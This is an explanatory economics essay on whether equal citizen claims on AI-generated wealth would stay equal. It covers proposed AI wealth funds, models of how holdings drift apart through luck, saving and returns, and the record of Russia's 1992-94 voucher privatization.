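# Would Equal Claims on AI-Produced Wealth Stay Equal? Evidence from Mass Privatization and Other Giveaways

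## The proposals, and what it would mean for claims to stay equal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI and robots that can do nearly all paid human work. If companies build it, total output could rise enormously while wages shrink to a small part of income, with the rest going to whoever owns the machines, data centers and companies that run them. Some politicians, economists and AI executives have therefore proposed giving every person an equal claim on that wealth. A claim is a legal right to part of an asset's income, use, sale value or votes, and the proposals differ considerably in which of these rights they would grant.

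In the 1990s, countries across the former Soviet bloc gave citizens equal rights to shares in state-owned companies. In several of these countries, a few people soon controlled the most important companies. Reconcentration, the return of income or control from many equal holders to a few, can happen even if the claims never formally change hands.

### Why ownership would decide income

Most households today live mainly on wages, so the distribution of shares and bonds matters less to them than the distribution of pay. That would change if AI replaced most labor. Any group's share of national income equals

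(1 − α) × its share of all wages + α × its share of all capital income,

where α is the capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners. As α approaches 1 the wage term vanishes, and a group's share of income becomes its share of capital.

In the United States, the top 10 percent own 93 percent of all equities, according to Gardels in *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*. Suppose, for illustration, that this tenth also earns 30 percent of wages and that all capital is as concentrated as equities are. The top tenth would then receive about 55 percent of all income if capital's share of income were 40 percent, and about 87 percent if it were 90 percent. Housing is more evenly spread than equities, so the true figures would be lower, but the top tenth's share would still rise with capital's share. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after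 AGI* that a large rise in the capital share would greatly increase inequality even if many well-paid jobs survived.

The same arithmetic shows that claims can stay perfectly equal and still leave most of the inequality in place if they are small. If a public fund took 5 percent of all capital from existing owners in proportion to their holdings and split the income evenly, the top tenth's share of capital income would fall from 93 percent to about 89 percent. If the fund took half, the share would fall to about 52 percent. Judging a proposal therefore requires asking both how large its claims are and whether they last. The history of privatization is mainly useful for the second question.

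### Ordering the designs by control

Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, order the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give citizens.

Near the bottom is universal basic income, under which the government pays everyone cash. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton are among those who have endorsed it. Citizens who live on such a payment influence the underlying capital only at the ballot box, by choosing the people who tax and regulate companies. (Below it Trammell and Ho place pure philanthropy, in which robot owners simply keep giving money away. They know of nobody who proposes relying on that.)

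A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, gives the state somewhat more control. The state votes as a shareholder and keeps collecting dividends even if the company moves abroad, where taxes and regulations might not reach. Alaska runs the best-known such fund that pays citizens directly, and its yearly payment since 2022 has ranged from $1,000 to $3,284 per person. The policy analyst Matt Bruenig has proposed a national version in which every American would hold one share, receive a dividend on it, and not be allowed to sell it (Fortune, 2024).

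Universal basic capital goes further and gives each person a holding of their own. Gardels, who edits *Noema Magazine* and favors the idea, describes several variants:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once proposed an American Equity Fund that would tax large companies at 2.5 percent of their market value every year, payable in shares. Such a levy accumulates. A fund that never sold would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years.
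- A plan that came out of a brainstorming session with technology executives would take 2 percent a year. Each adult who votes in elections would get an account that tracks the stock market, with no withdrawals for at least 20 years.
- Congress has already created a small version for children, with a $1,000 federal deposit that stays invested until the child turns 18. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, so the accounts begin to diverge as soon as richer parents start paying in.

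The most extreme proposal Trammell and Ho describe is universal basic capital with "kill switches". Each citizen would own particular equipment and have a device that could direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. They concede that this sounds cartoonish and would carry immense risks, but they include it because it takes the principle to its limit. Citizens could switch off capital much as workers can now go on strike.

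One well-known idea does not fit the scale. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman suggested that everybody might get a "slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning a share of the processing power that runs a future OpenAI model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to something like cancer research. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, the holder of a slice would decide what it is used for, but would have no vote in the company that houses the machines and could not stop it from changing the terms.

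The usual reason for wanting control as well as income is political. Democracy and the welfare state developed after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because elites needed workers, and urban, literate workers could organize. The worry is that if human labor loses its value, a basic income will last only as long as the state and the owners of capital keep supporting people they no longer need. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every rich country already makes large transfers to the elderly and the disabled, whose labor earns little. Still, they understand why people would want a firmer guarantee than the continued good behavior of the wealthy.

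Even someone who wants that guarantee might prefer cash, because people could use their basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for a state to hand over capital directly. Many people might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership could harm everyone else, for instance by giving the richest undue political power. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, and can invest in private companies that are closed to them. If people would save too little out of a cash income, many of them would probably also sell their shares, and a scheme that lets them sell freely would in effect pay them cash.

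### Where the proposals stand

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in an April 2026 paper on industrial policy. The fund would invest in leading AI developers and in companies that adopt AI, and its returns could go to American households (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on the page that introduces the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

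By then, Altman had been privately pitching government ownership to officials for more than a year. On June 5, President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) cites industry sources who said each company would likely donate between 1 and 5 percent of its equity. On July 2, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed a 5 percent stake and wanted other American AI companies to give the same. Reuters could not immediately verify this report (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Tom's Hardware noted that no other company had signaled it would take part.

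*Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, values a 5 percent stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $125 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value a year, each person would get a little over $6 annually. The stake would also bring little influence. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes all of the company's directors, as Forkast pointed out. The closest precedent, the government's 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, is passive.

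Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock, so that founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. Whenever the company later issued shares to anyone else, including employees, it would have to give the public an equal number. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares.

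Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 percent annual payout could give everyone more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 a person. The source of the cash is less clear. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders told reporters that it would come from the dividends the companies pay, but acknowledged that many of them are not yet profitable. Roll Call also wrote that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill provides only that no payout shall require a sale. It contains no general ban on selling. The bill also does not give any citizen a fixed sum, since Congress would divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care and housing.

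Other proposals are less detailed. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called on June 26 for a national fund with a major stake in the AI economy, but Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026) gives little further information. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that large and permanent job losses would probably call for long-term income support, and named universal basic income and "universal capital accounts" as possible ways to provide it. Anthropic is also exploring what it calls a "digital dividend", according to The Financial Express.

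The proposals had made little progress by the autumn. In June, Roll Call judged that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical essay published on October 7, still described the AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion.

### Four rights inside a claim

"A stake in AI" can include any of four rights: to receive income from the asset, to use the asset, to sell the claim, and to vote on how others run the asset. An ordinary share gives its owner income, votes and the right to sell, but no right of use. Owning stock in an airline, for example, does not entitle anyone to fly on its planes. A tenant has the right of use but usually cannot sell it. Lawmakers can combine the four rights more or less as they like, as the proposals above do.

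| Design | Income | Use | Sale by the citizen | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Equal cash payment | None | Nothing to sell, unless the law lets people borrow against future payments | None |
| Sanders's fund | Whatever mix of payments and services Congress chooses | None | Nothing to sell | A public commission |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Returns could go to citizens | None | Open | Open |
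| Bruenig's fund | Equal dividend | None | Never | The state fund |
| 20-year accounts | Growth of the account, on withdrawal | None | After 20 years | None, since the account only tracks the market |
| Slice of compute | Whatever the holder can earn with it | Full | Yes | None |

Altman's compute idea is the most permissive about resale, and Bruenig's fund is the strictest. The donated stake, the plan with the most political momentum in 2026, has no settled rule on resale. Trump's "pieces" might mean personal shares or units in a fund, and the two would work very differently once people held them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, told Nolan that more basic questions were also unresolved, including whether the fund would vote its shares and how a dividend would reach households.

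### Three ways to lose equality

The simplest way for equal claims to become unequal is for some holders to sell theirs to others. A sale at a fair price does not immediately make the seller poorer, because the seller receives money equal to the claim's value. The seller loses out if the price was too low, or later, once the money is gone and the income from the claim goes to someone else.

People can also lose the value of a claim without selling it. Managers might sell the company's output cheaply to a firm of their own, which is one form of asset stripping. Or they might dilute the other shareholders by issuing new shares to themselves at a low price. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has a million shares, of which citizens hold 50,000, worth $5 million. The company then issues another million shares to insiders at $10 each. It is now worth $110 million and has two million shares,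 so each share is worth $55, and the citizens' holding has dropped to $2.75 million even though they sold nothing. If the insiders had paid the full $100 a share, the citizens' holding would still be worth $5 million, but their share of the votes would have halved.

Finally, those in power can change the rules. A legislature can cut the dividend, restrict who receives it, or sell the fund's best assets to a favored buyer. Russia's government did something close to this in 1995, when it kept stakes in several of the most valuable companies out of the equal distribution and let a few bankers acquire them.

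On Trammell and Ho's scale, more individual control tends to protect citizens against new rules but make them much easier to buy out. Citizens who hold nothing personally, as under Sanders's bill, have nothing to sell, but an ordinary act of Congress could end their payments. It would be harder to take shares that citizens hold themselves, because the state would have to seize property from millions of named people. Emptying threatens both groups, because both depend on a company that someone else manages.

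### Measuring concentration

Three measures recur in the evidence. A top share is the share of the total that the richest 1 percent or 10 percent hold. The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. It is the average difference in holdings across all pairs of people, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population holds everything. Voting control is the share of votes that one person or allied group can cast.

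They can disagree badly. Imagine ten people who start with one claim each.

| What happens | Share held by the top tenth | Gini of claims | Largest voting block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their claim | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Five people sell to a sixth | 60% | 0.7 | 60% |
| Everyone keeps their claim, but one manager casts all the votes | 10% | 0 | 100% |

The last row is as equal as the first by the usual measures of inequality. Asset stripping can go undetected in all three columns. If one of the ten diverts 80 percent of the profit and the rest is split evenly among all ten, the claims and votes look unchanged, but the Gini coefficient of income rises from 0 to 0.72. Evidence about who holds the certificates therefore tells us little about who gets the money.

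A shareholder also rarely needs a majority of the votes to control a company. Someone with 30 percent can outvote everyone else if holders of only two in five of the remaining shares vote, since those shares come to 28 percent of the total. Small shareholders often do not vote, and in a scheme with hundreds of millions of equal holders, every shareholder would be small.

### The largest test available

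The post-communist giveaways are the closest thing to a trial of equal claims on a whole economy. Beginning in October 1992, Russia issued a voucher, a certificate exchangeable for shares in state companies, to nearly every one of its roughly 148 million people. Czechoslovakia had begun selling booklets of voucher points for a modest fee shortly before, and Poland and many other countries later ran their own versions. Alaska's dividend has run for longer, but it covers fewer than a million people and pays them from a financial fund. The voucher programs distributed shares in operating companies, with managers, workers and votes, which is much closer to handing out shares in AI developers. The programs also differed in ways that help separate causes. Russians could sell their vouchers for cash at once, Czechs could not legally sell their points but could entrust them to private funds, and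 Poland designed the funds itself. The main weakness of this evidence is that the programs coincided with collapsing output, high inflation in many of the countries, and courts that could barely enforce contracts. Some of the reconcentration that followed was theft, but some might have happened even among honest people under good laws, and that part is more worrying for any country that expects its institutions to protect it.

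## How equal holdings drift apart without fraud or force

Suppose every citizen receives the same holding, the law protects it perfectly, and nobody sells at a bad price. The holdings will still become unequal if some people earn higher returns than others or spend less of what they earn.

### Luck

Suppose first that everyone puts their holding into a different investment with the same expected return, reinvests all the proceeds, and each year has a good or bad result unrelated to anyone else's. Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly shock to the logarithm of wealth. (For moderate values this is close to the standard deviation of the percentage return.) Returns multiply, so their logarithms add, and the variances of independent shocks add as well. After t years the logarithm of wealth therefore has variance s²t and standard deviation s√t. The sum of many independent shocks is roughly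 normal, which makes wealth itself roughly lognormal, and the Gini coefficient of a lognormal distribution has an exact formula:

Gini = erf(s√t / 2)

The error function erf(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within x√2 of zero. The share of the richest 1 percent is the probability that such a variable exceeds 2.33 − s√t.

With s = 0.2 and t = 25, s√t equals 1. The Gini coefficient is then about 0.52, and the richest 1 percent own about 9 percent of the total wealth. About 69 percent of people hold less than the average, although everyone started with the same amount and invested with equal skill.

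| Yearly shock (s) | Gini after 25 years | Top 1% share after 25 years | Gini after 100 years | Top 1% share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3% | 0.52 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 9% | 0.84 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 37% | over 0.99 | 95% |

The average return does not appear in the formula, so chance would not make equal holdings diverge any faster in an economy growing at 30 percent a year, unless that growth also made individual returns more variable.

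This kind of drift arises only when people earn different returns. If everyone holds the same index fund, a crash that halves every holding leaves the Gini coefficient at 0. Someone who keeps half their money in the common fund and half in a pick of their own cuts s from 0.2 to 0.1. A national fund, or accounts that must track the whole market, would therefore remove this source of drift completely, but shares that people may swap for other shares would not.

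In *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz and Fernholz (2014) modeled households that live forever and have the same pay, patience and investing ability, but each have their own risky investment. They proved that if nothing counteracts the resulting divergence, the richest household's share of all wealth, averaged over time, tends to 100 percent. The richest household occasionally changes, but wealth then becomes concentrated again.

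This takes a very long time. In the main simulation, a million households started equal and each put half its total wealth (including the value of future wages) at risk, which made s equal to 0.1. The Gini coefficient reached 0.5 within a century and 0.8 within four centuries. The richest 1 percent needed about 300 years to reach a third of all wealth, their share in the United States in 2001.

A modest amount of continuing redistribution would stop the process. Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, combined random returns with trade that moves everyone's wealth toward the average at a rate J per year. The fraction of people richer than W then falls, at the top, in proportion to W^(−μ), where

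μ = 1 + J/σ²

and σ² is half of s². A larger μ means fewer extreme fortunes. In the absence of an income tax, a yearly tax on wealth that the state pays back in equal amounts simply adds to J. A wealth tax that the state keeps does nothing to μ.

Their illustrative values are 10 percent for σ and 1 percent a year for J, so μ is 2. Their formula then gives a Gini coefficient of exactly 0.5, which stays there instead of rising toward 1. If J were 3 percent, the Gini would settle at about 0.31.

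Wages now do much of this equalizing, because they add proportionally more to small fortunes than to large ones. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (2022) proves that if wealth grows randomly and richer people do not earn lower returns, wealth concentrates without limit unless average labor income grows at least in proportion to average wealth. AGI would probably keep labor income from growing that fast. An equal dividend could replace wages, but it would have to grow with total wealth. A basic income fixed in dollars would gradually become too small to matter.

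### Saving

An index fund does not help with the second source of drift. Let two groups start with equal wealth and earn the same return r, but let one reinvest a fraction a of its returns and the other a smaller fraction b. With continuous compounding, the ratio of their wealth after t years is

e^((a − b)rt)

and it doubles every ln 2 / ((a − b)r) years. If the groups reinvest 90 and 50 percent, the ratio doubles in about 35 years at a 5 percent return, and in about 6 years at 30 percent. A gap that now opens over a working life would open within two presidential terms.

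By the time savers have become twice as rich relative to spenders, their wealth has grown about 4.8-fold and the spenders' about 2.4-fold, whatever the return. Each doubling of the economy therefore brings as much inequality under fast growth as under slow growth, but it happens sooner, so a legislature has less time to notice and respond.

Differences in saving also widen inequality more than luck does in the long run, because their effect on the logarithm of wealth grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. This assumes that the same people keep saving more than others, since most of the effect would cancel out if people took turns being thrifty.

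Households would probably continue to differ in how much they save. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite evidence that the rich have historically saved more than the poor. They doubt that the main reason is the poor's need to spend on necessities, because the pattern continues up the whole income distribution. A giveaway would also equalize only the new claim. A family with a large portfolio can leave its new shares alone for decades, while a family with debts may have to spend the income or sell.

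### How unequal are returns in practice?

Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, measured returns for every taxpayer in Norway from 2005 to 2015. Norway taxes wealth, so its records cover what people own, including private businesses, as well as what they earn. Annual returns were 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th. After taxes, the gap was 10 points.

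That figure is a poor guide to equal claims on AI wealth. Norwegians at the 10th percentile owed more than they owned, and interest on their debts pushed their returns far below zero, whereas everyone given AI shares would start with a positive holding. For financial wealth alone, which is more like AI shares, the gap in returns between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 1.6 percentage points. If that gap persisted between two groups, the ratio of their wealth would double in about 43 years.

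Much of this smaller gap arises because wealthier people hold more stocks and fewer bank deposits. The gap also shrinks when Fagereng and colleagues assume that all deposits earn the same rate. But they found that richer people also earned higher returns within narrow asset classes, and that some people persistently earned more than others even on insured deposits, where risk should play no part. After they controlled for wealth, risk and other observable differences, the lasting part of each person's return on net worth had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across individuals.

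With s = 0.2, luck contributes more to inequality than a persistent spread of 5 points for the first 16 years, and less after that. But the 5 points include housing, debt and family businesses, so the spread should be much smaller among people who merely hold the same kinds of shares.

Private businesses had by far the most unequal returns, with a standard deviation of 52 percent. They averaged 10.4 percent a year, against 4.2 percent for risky financial assets such as listed shares and mutual funds. American evidence suggests that access to private companies matters at the very top of the wealth distribution. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, found that the share of early-stage financing from wealthy Americans tripled between 2004 and 2022. In their simulations, these investors' excess returns account for 26 percent of the growth in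 the wealth share of the richest 0.5 percent from 2010 to 2022.

The observed speed of change is also evidence against luck as the explanation. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) shows that models in which people's incomes grow by random percentages respond far too slowly to explain the rise in top American incomes since the 1970s. In one version, which puts a floor under incomes, the distribution approaches its new long-run shape at a yearly rate of σ²/(8η²), where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and η is the inverse of the exponent that Bouchaud and Mézard call μ. With σ = 0.2 and μ = 2, closing half the distance takes about 35 years, and the top of the distribution adjusts more slowly.

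Gabaix and colleagues found that the models become fast enough if some people have persistently higher growth than others, or if shocks favor those who are already high up. Their data concern income, but they write that the same criticism and remedies apply to models of wealth.

This drift is too slow to explain what happened in the 1990s. Even with s = 0.4, two years of luck alone would raise the Gini coefficient from 0 to only about 0.31. Where a few owners ended up with most of the equal claims within two or three years, other people must have sold theirs or lost control of them.

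### Would equally good advice freeze the distribution?

Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, has argued that AGI would end social mobility. The blogger Scott Alexander summarizes the argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Nobody could get rich by working or founding a company, since AI would do both better. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and so would earn the same return. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth would stay roughly as it was when AGI arrived.

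Laine means this as a warning, but a process that preserves every ratio between people's holdings would also keep equal claims equal. The claims would add to existing wealth, however, not replace it. If a fund held only 5 percent of all capital, most of today's inequality would remain, and the same process would preserve it.

Equal advice is not enough to keep the distribution of wealth fixed, though. Trammell and Patel list four conditions for that: people must face the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save the same fraction of their income and earn the same return. Even under these conditions, Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, because ownership of the companies that would gain most is so concentrated. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

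Alexander's reply shows how much depends on equal saving. He imagines a basic income of $50,000 and an early period in which money grows a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000, even though the same return was available to both. Elsewhere, Alexander writes that inequality would stop increasing after the transition, which is hard to reconcile with this example.

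People with identical advisers may also choose different amounts of risk. Suppose the market returns 7 percent on average with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and a safe asset returns 3 percent. Over the long run, someone who puts all their wealth in the market earns about 5 percent a year, and someone who puts in half earns 4.5 percent. Someone who borrows to invest twice their wealth earns only 3 percent, because large losses compound. The first investor follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that people who invest roughly this way will eventually own almost everything if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities. With a gap of half a percentage point, the ratio of two people's wealth takes about 140 years to double, so differences in risk matter less than differences in saving unless people take very different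 risks.

### Better returns for large investors

Trammell and Patel disagree with the frozen picture mainly on the fourth condition. They expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, because some investments have fixed costs that only a large investor can spread. A person with a billion dollars can also spend more on AI advice than a person with a thousand.

Their chief example is private companies. Young firms do much of their growing before they list on a stock exchange, when most of the public cannot invest in them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology and other intangible assets. Outsiders find these hard to value, and publishing the details can destroy the company's advantage. Small investors who cannot investigate a company will therefore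 pay less for its shares than large investors who can. Trammell and Patel add that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to bear the cost of going public to reach everyone else's savings.

They accept that AI could have the opposite effect, by making intangible assets easier to value or small savings easier to pool, and they don't claim to know which effect will be stronger. The barrier is also partly legal. According to a summary of the research behind *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, American securities rules generally let only wealthy individuals invest in private companies, and Congress could change that.

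*Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* models an economy in which only people above a certain level of wealth can invest in innovative private firms. If millions of people received equal accounts below such a threshold, those who crossed it first, through luck or thrift, would start earning more than the rest, and the gap would grow. A single national fund, however, would be large enough to invest in these firms from the first day, and every citizen would get the same return.

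The forecast also depends on how easily machines can replace workers. The usual evidence is that capital and labor need each other, since a third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands. Accumulating capital then lowers returns and raises wages, which has kept saving by the rich from becoming self-reinforcing. Albrecht explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that economists measure how easily capital replaces labor with the elasticity of substitution, which most studies put well below one. The spiral that the economist Thomas Piketty described requires an elasticity above one. Trammell and Patel agree that Piketty was wrong about the past, but think that full automation would make him right. That seems correct if AGI means machines that can do nearly all paid work. If some essential work still needed people, wages could keep rising and equal claims would matter less.

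In *Dos Capital*, the critic thezvi lists further assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated: humans remain the main owners of capital, they keep control of their decisions while machines are smarter than they are, and property rights survive at any scale of inequality. Laine's freeze depends on these assumptions just as much, and if they fail, the drift among human owners becomes a minor problem.

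### Heirs, newcomers and taxes

Inheritance can make equal holdings unequal because families differ in size. An only child would inherit four times as much as each of four siblings, and without wages the siblings would have no obvious way to catch up. Inheritance can also break up large fortunes. Alexander notes that a tycoon with four children who each have four more leaves every grandchild a sixteenth of the original.

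Fernholz and Fernholz show that bequests reduce inequality only if rich families pass on a smaller proportion of their wealth than poor ones do. It makes no difference whether the proportions are around 1 percent or around 99. In their model, bequests can reduce inequality only where households also have secure income from work. Trammell and Patel expect fortunes to become harder to waste as more families use trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital.

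A larger problem is that people born after the handout start with whatever their parents give them, unless the scheme also endows them. Even an equal yearly payment can leave older people much richer than younger ones. Someone who reinvests a fixed payment for 40 years at a 5 percent return ends up with about 128 payments' worth of capital. At 30 percent, the total is more than 500,000 payments, while a newcomer has only one. If the payment instead grew at the same rate as capital, the older person would have 40 times the current payment at either return. Linking the payment to total wealth therefore protects the young as well as the poor.

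Alexander thinks taxes are quite likely to prevent the frozen outcome, because voters who tolerate billionaires as a source of growth may not tolerate idle, immortal ones. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because the state would no longer need large rewards to encourage work. But they worry that capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or after a year at a 100 percent return.

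The kind of tax matters too. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an automating economy with differences in returns based on the Norwegian estimates. Without intervention, the Gini coefficient of wealth was about 0.63. Wealth taxes cut it to about 0.15, even with some avoidance and flight abroad, while an income tax that funded a basic income left it almost unchanged. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the contrast makes sense because a payment that people spend does not give them capital. Wossnig also found that a country whose AI belongs to foreigners cannot reach those owners by taxing its residents' wealth.

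A flat tax would also not be enough if some investors kept earning higher returns. In Bouchaud and Mézard's model everyone has the same expected return, so a small levy, shared out equally, limits the inequality that luck creates. But if a tiny group always earns d more than everyone else, and the levy rate J is smaller than d, the group ends up with roughly 1 − J/d of all wealth. With an advantage of 2 percentage points and a 1 percent levy, it would hold about half. Trammell and Patel therefore favor taxes that take a larger proportion from larger fortunes. They also suggest that the state might have to limit how much people can spend each year, so that the poorest don't use up the assets they and their children will live on.

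## Why first-time owners sold early and cheaply: Russia's vouchers, 1992 to 1994

Differences in thrift and luck take decades to make equal holdings unequal, but about 30 percent of Russian citizens had sold their equal vouchers within two years, for between roughly $6 and $30. Because these sales were legal and vouchers traded on open exchanges, they show how much equality a giveaway can lose before anyone steals from the new owners.

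### How a voucher became a share

The voucher was a political compromise. A 1991 law had promised every Russian a privatization check that nobody could trade, while radical reformers wanted to privatize without checks. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the state privatization agency, accepted the check but made it freely tradable, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher*.

Savings banks began handing out vouchers on October 1, 1992. Every man, woman and child could buy one for 25 rubles, a few cents. Each had a face value of 10,000 rubles, or $33 at that day's exchange rate, according to The Moscow Times' *Privatization Gets Off to Slow Start*. Russians had collected nearly all of the 148 million vouchers by the end of January 1993. The vouchers were due to expire at the end of that year, but the government extended the deadline to the middle of 1994.

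A holder could exchange the voucher for shares in a company, hand it to a voucher fund in return for shares in the fund, or sell it. But a company's own workers and managers chose their portion before the public could bid. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, describe three options:

- Workers and managers together could buy 51 percent of the shares, all with votes, at 1.7 times the July 1992 book value of the company's assets.
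- Workers could receive 25 percent free, but without votes. Top managers could buy 5 percent at a nominal price, and the staff could later buy another 10 percent at a discount.
- Managers could buy up to 40 percent very cheaply if they promised to keep the company out of bankruptcy.

By July 1993, 78 percent of companies had chosen the 51 percent option, usually on the grounds that outsiders might otherwise take control. Only about 1 percent had chosen the managers' option. The price of the 51 percent stake was seldom an obstacle. *Russia*, a collection of World Bank conference papers (Lieberman and Nellis 1995), puts inflation in 1992 at over 1,000 percent, and a multiplier of 1.7 offset very little of that. Workers could also pay with vouchers or the company's own retained earnings.

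Ownership would have been far from equal even if nobody had sold a voucher, because most shares were never offered to the general public. The rules normally set aside at least 29 percent of a company's shares for voucher auctions, but companies sold only about 21 percent this way on average. The companies privatized by mid-1994 employed about 14 million people, fewer than one Russian in ten, and in most of them the staff had the first right to buy half the shares. Other Russians, such as teachers and soldiers, could bid only for the shares sold at auction.

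A typical auction lasted two to six weeks and took place in the company's home region. About 95 percent of bids were of the simplest kind, in which people handed in vouchers without naming a price. The organizers then divided the shares on offer by the number of vouchers:

shares per voucher = shares on offer / vouchers handed in

If a company offered 1,000 shares and attracted 40 vouchers, each voucher bought 25 shares. If it attracted 4,000, each bought a quarter of a share. Bidders could instead set a minimum number of shares per voucher, and they got the voucher back if the auction would have given them fewer.

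### What the designers wanted

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny are economists who advised the Russian government on the program, so they know it firsthand but also have a stake in its reputation. In a second paper, *Voucher privatization* (1994), they argue that politics dictated most of the program's design.

Czechoslovakia denominated its vouchers in points, so they had no face value to trade below. Russia's government chose rubles because a certificate marked 10,000 rubles looked like a real gift and would be harder for a later government to cancel than a booklet of points. But within two months the vouchers were trading 60 percent below face value, which caused what Boycko and colleagues call a serious political problem.

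They had also considered the main objection to letting people sell, which was that rich buyers could take advantage of poor sellers if vouchers sold for less than the underlying assets were worth. Czechoslovakia, Lithuania and Mongolia all prohibited trading. Boycko and colleagues replied that people with pressing needs would sell anyway, and would get worse prices on a black market. They thought an open market, where buyers had to compete, would protect the poor best.

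They also favored trading because they wanted some concentration of ownership. An investor with a tenth of a company might supervise its manager, which a million small shareholders would not do. Political resistance kept the government from imposing large shareholders directly, so it relied on investors to buy up vouchers and bid for big blocks of shares. This worked at ZIL, a truck maker with more than 100,000 employees. ZIL auctioned 30 percent of its shares, and seven large investors, who appeared to have business ties with one another, bought shares amounting to 28 percent of the company.

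To protect amateurs, the auctions allowed simple bids, which named no price. Book values were not adjusted for inflation, so a company might be worth nothing or a hundred times its book value. If everyone had been required to name a price, small investors would have missed the good companies and ended up with the bad ones. With a simple bid, they always got some shares, at the same price as the professionals.

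The 51 percent option and the local auctions were concessions to the people who already ran the companies. Managers had a strong lobby in parliament and could obstruct the privatization of their own firms. Another group in parliament demanded complete worker ownership. Boycko and colleagues think the reformers could defeat the managers' lobby only by giving workers a large stake. The reformers also rejected ready-made, Polish-style investment funds, partly because managers would have fought any plan that gave their firms powerful shareholders from the start.

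### What people did with their vouchers

In the spring of 1994, pollsters asked 1,201 people across Russia what they had done with their vouchers. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* gives the results, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points:

| Use of the voucher | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Sold it for cash | 30% |
| Gave it to a voucher fund in return for shares | 28% |
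| Bought shares in their own employer | 10% |
| Bought shares in another company | 8% |
| Gave it away | 12% |
| Nothing | 12% |

This is one poll, but other evidence supports at least part of it. Estimates of the funds' share of all vouchers range from 23 percent, in *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, to about 30 percent, in Lieberman and Nellis. (Many people who chose a fund did badly, but for different reasons from those who sold.)

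If there were only a few buyers, sales by 30 percent of holders would raise the Gini coefficient of voucher holdings from 0 to about 0.51, far more than luck alone could have done in two years.

The people who gave their vouchers away probably lost less than the figure suggests, since some vouchers stayed in the family. President Yeltsin gave his to his daughter, and two people interviewed by The Moscow Times had given theirs to a parent. Those who did nothing with their vouchers lost their full value when the vouchers expired, and in effect their share went to strangers. If the number of shares on offer was fixed and 12 percent of vouchers never reached an auction, each remaining voucher bought about 14 percent more shares.

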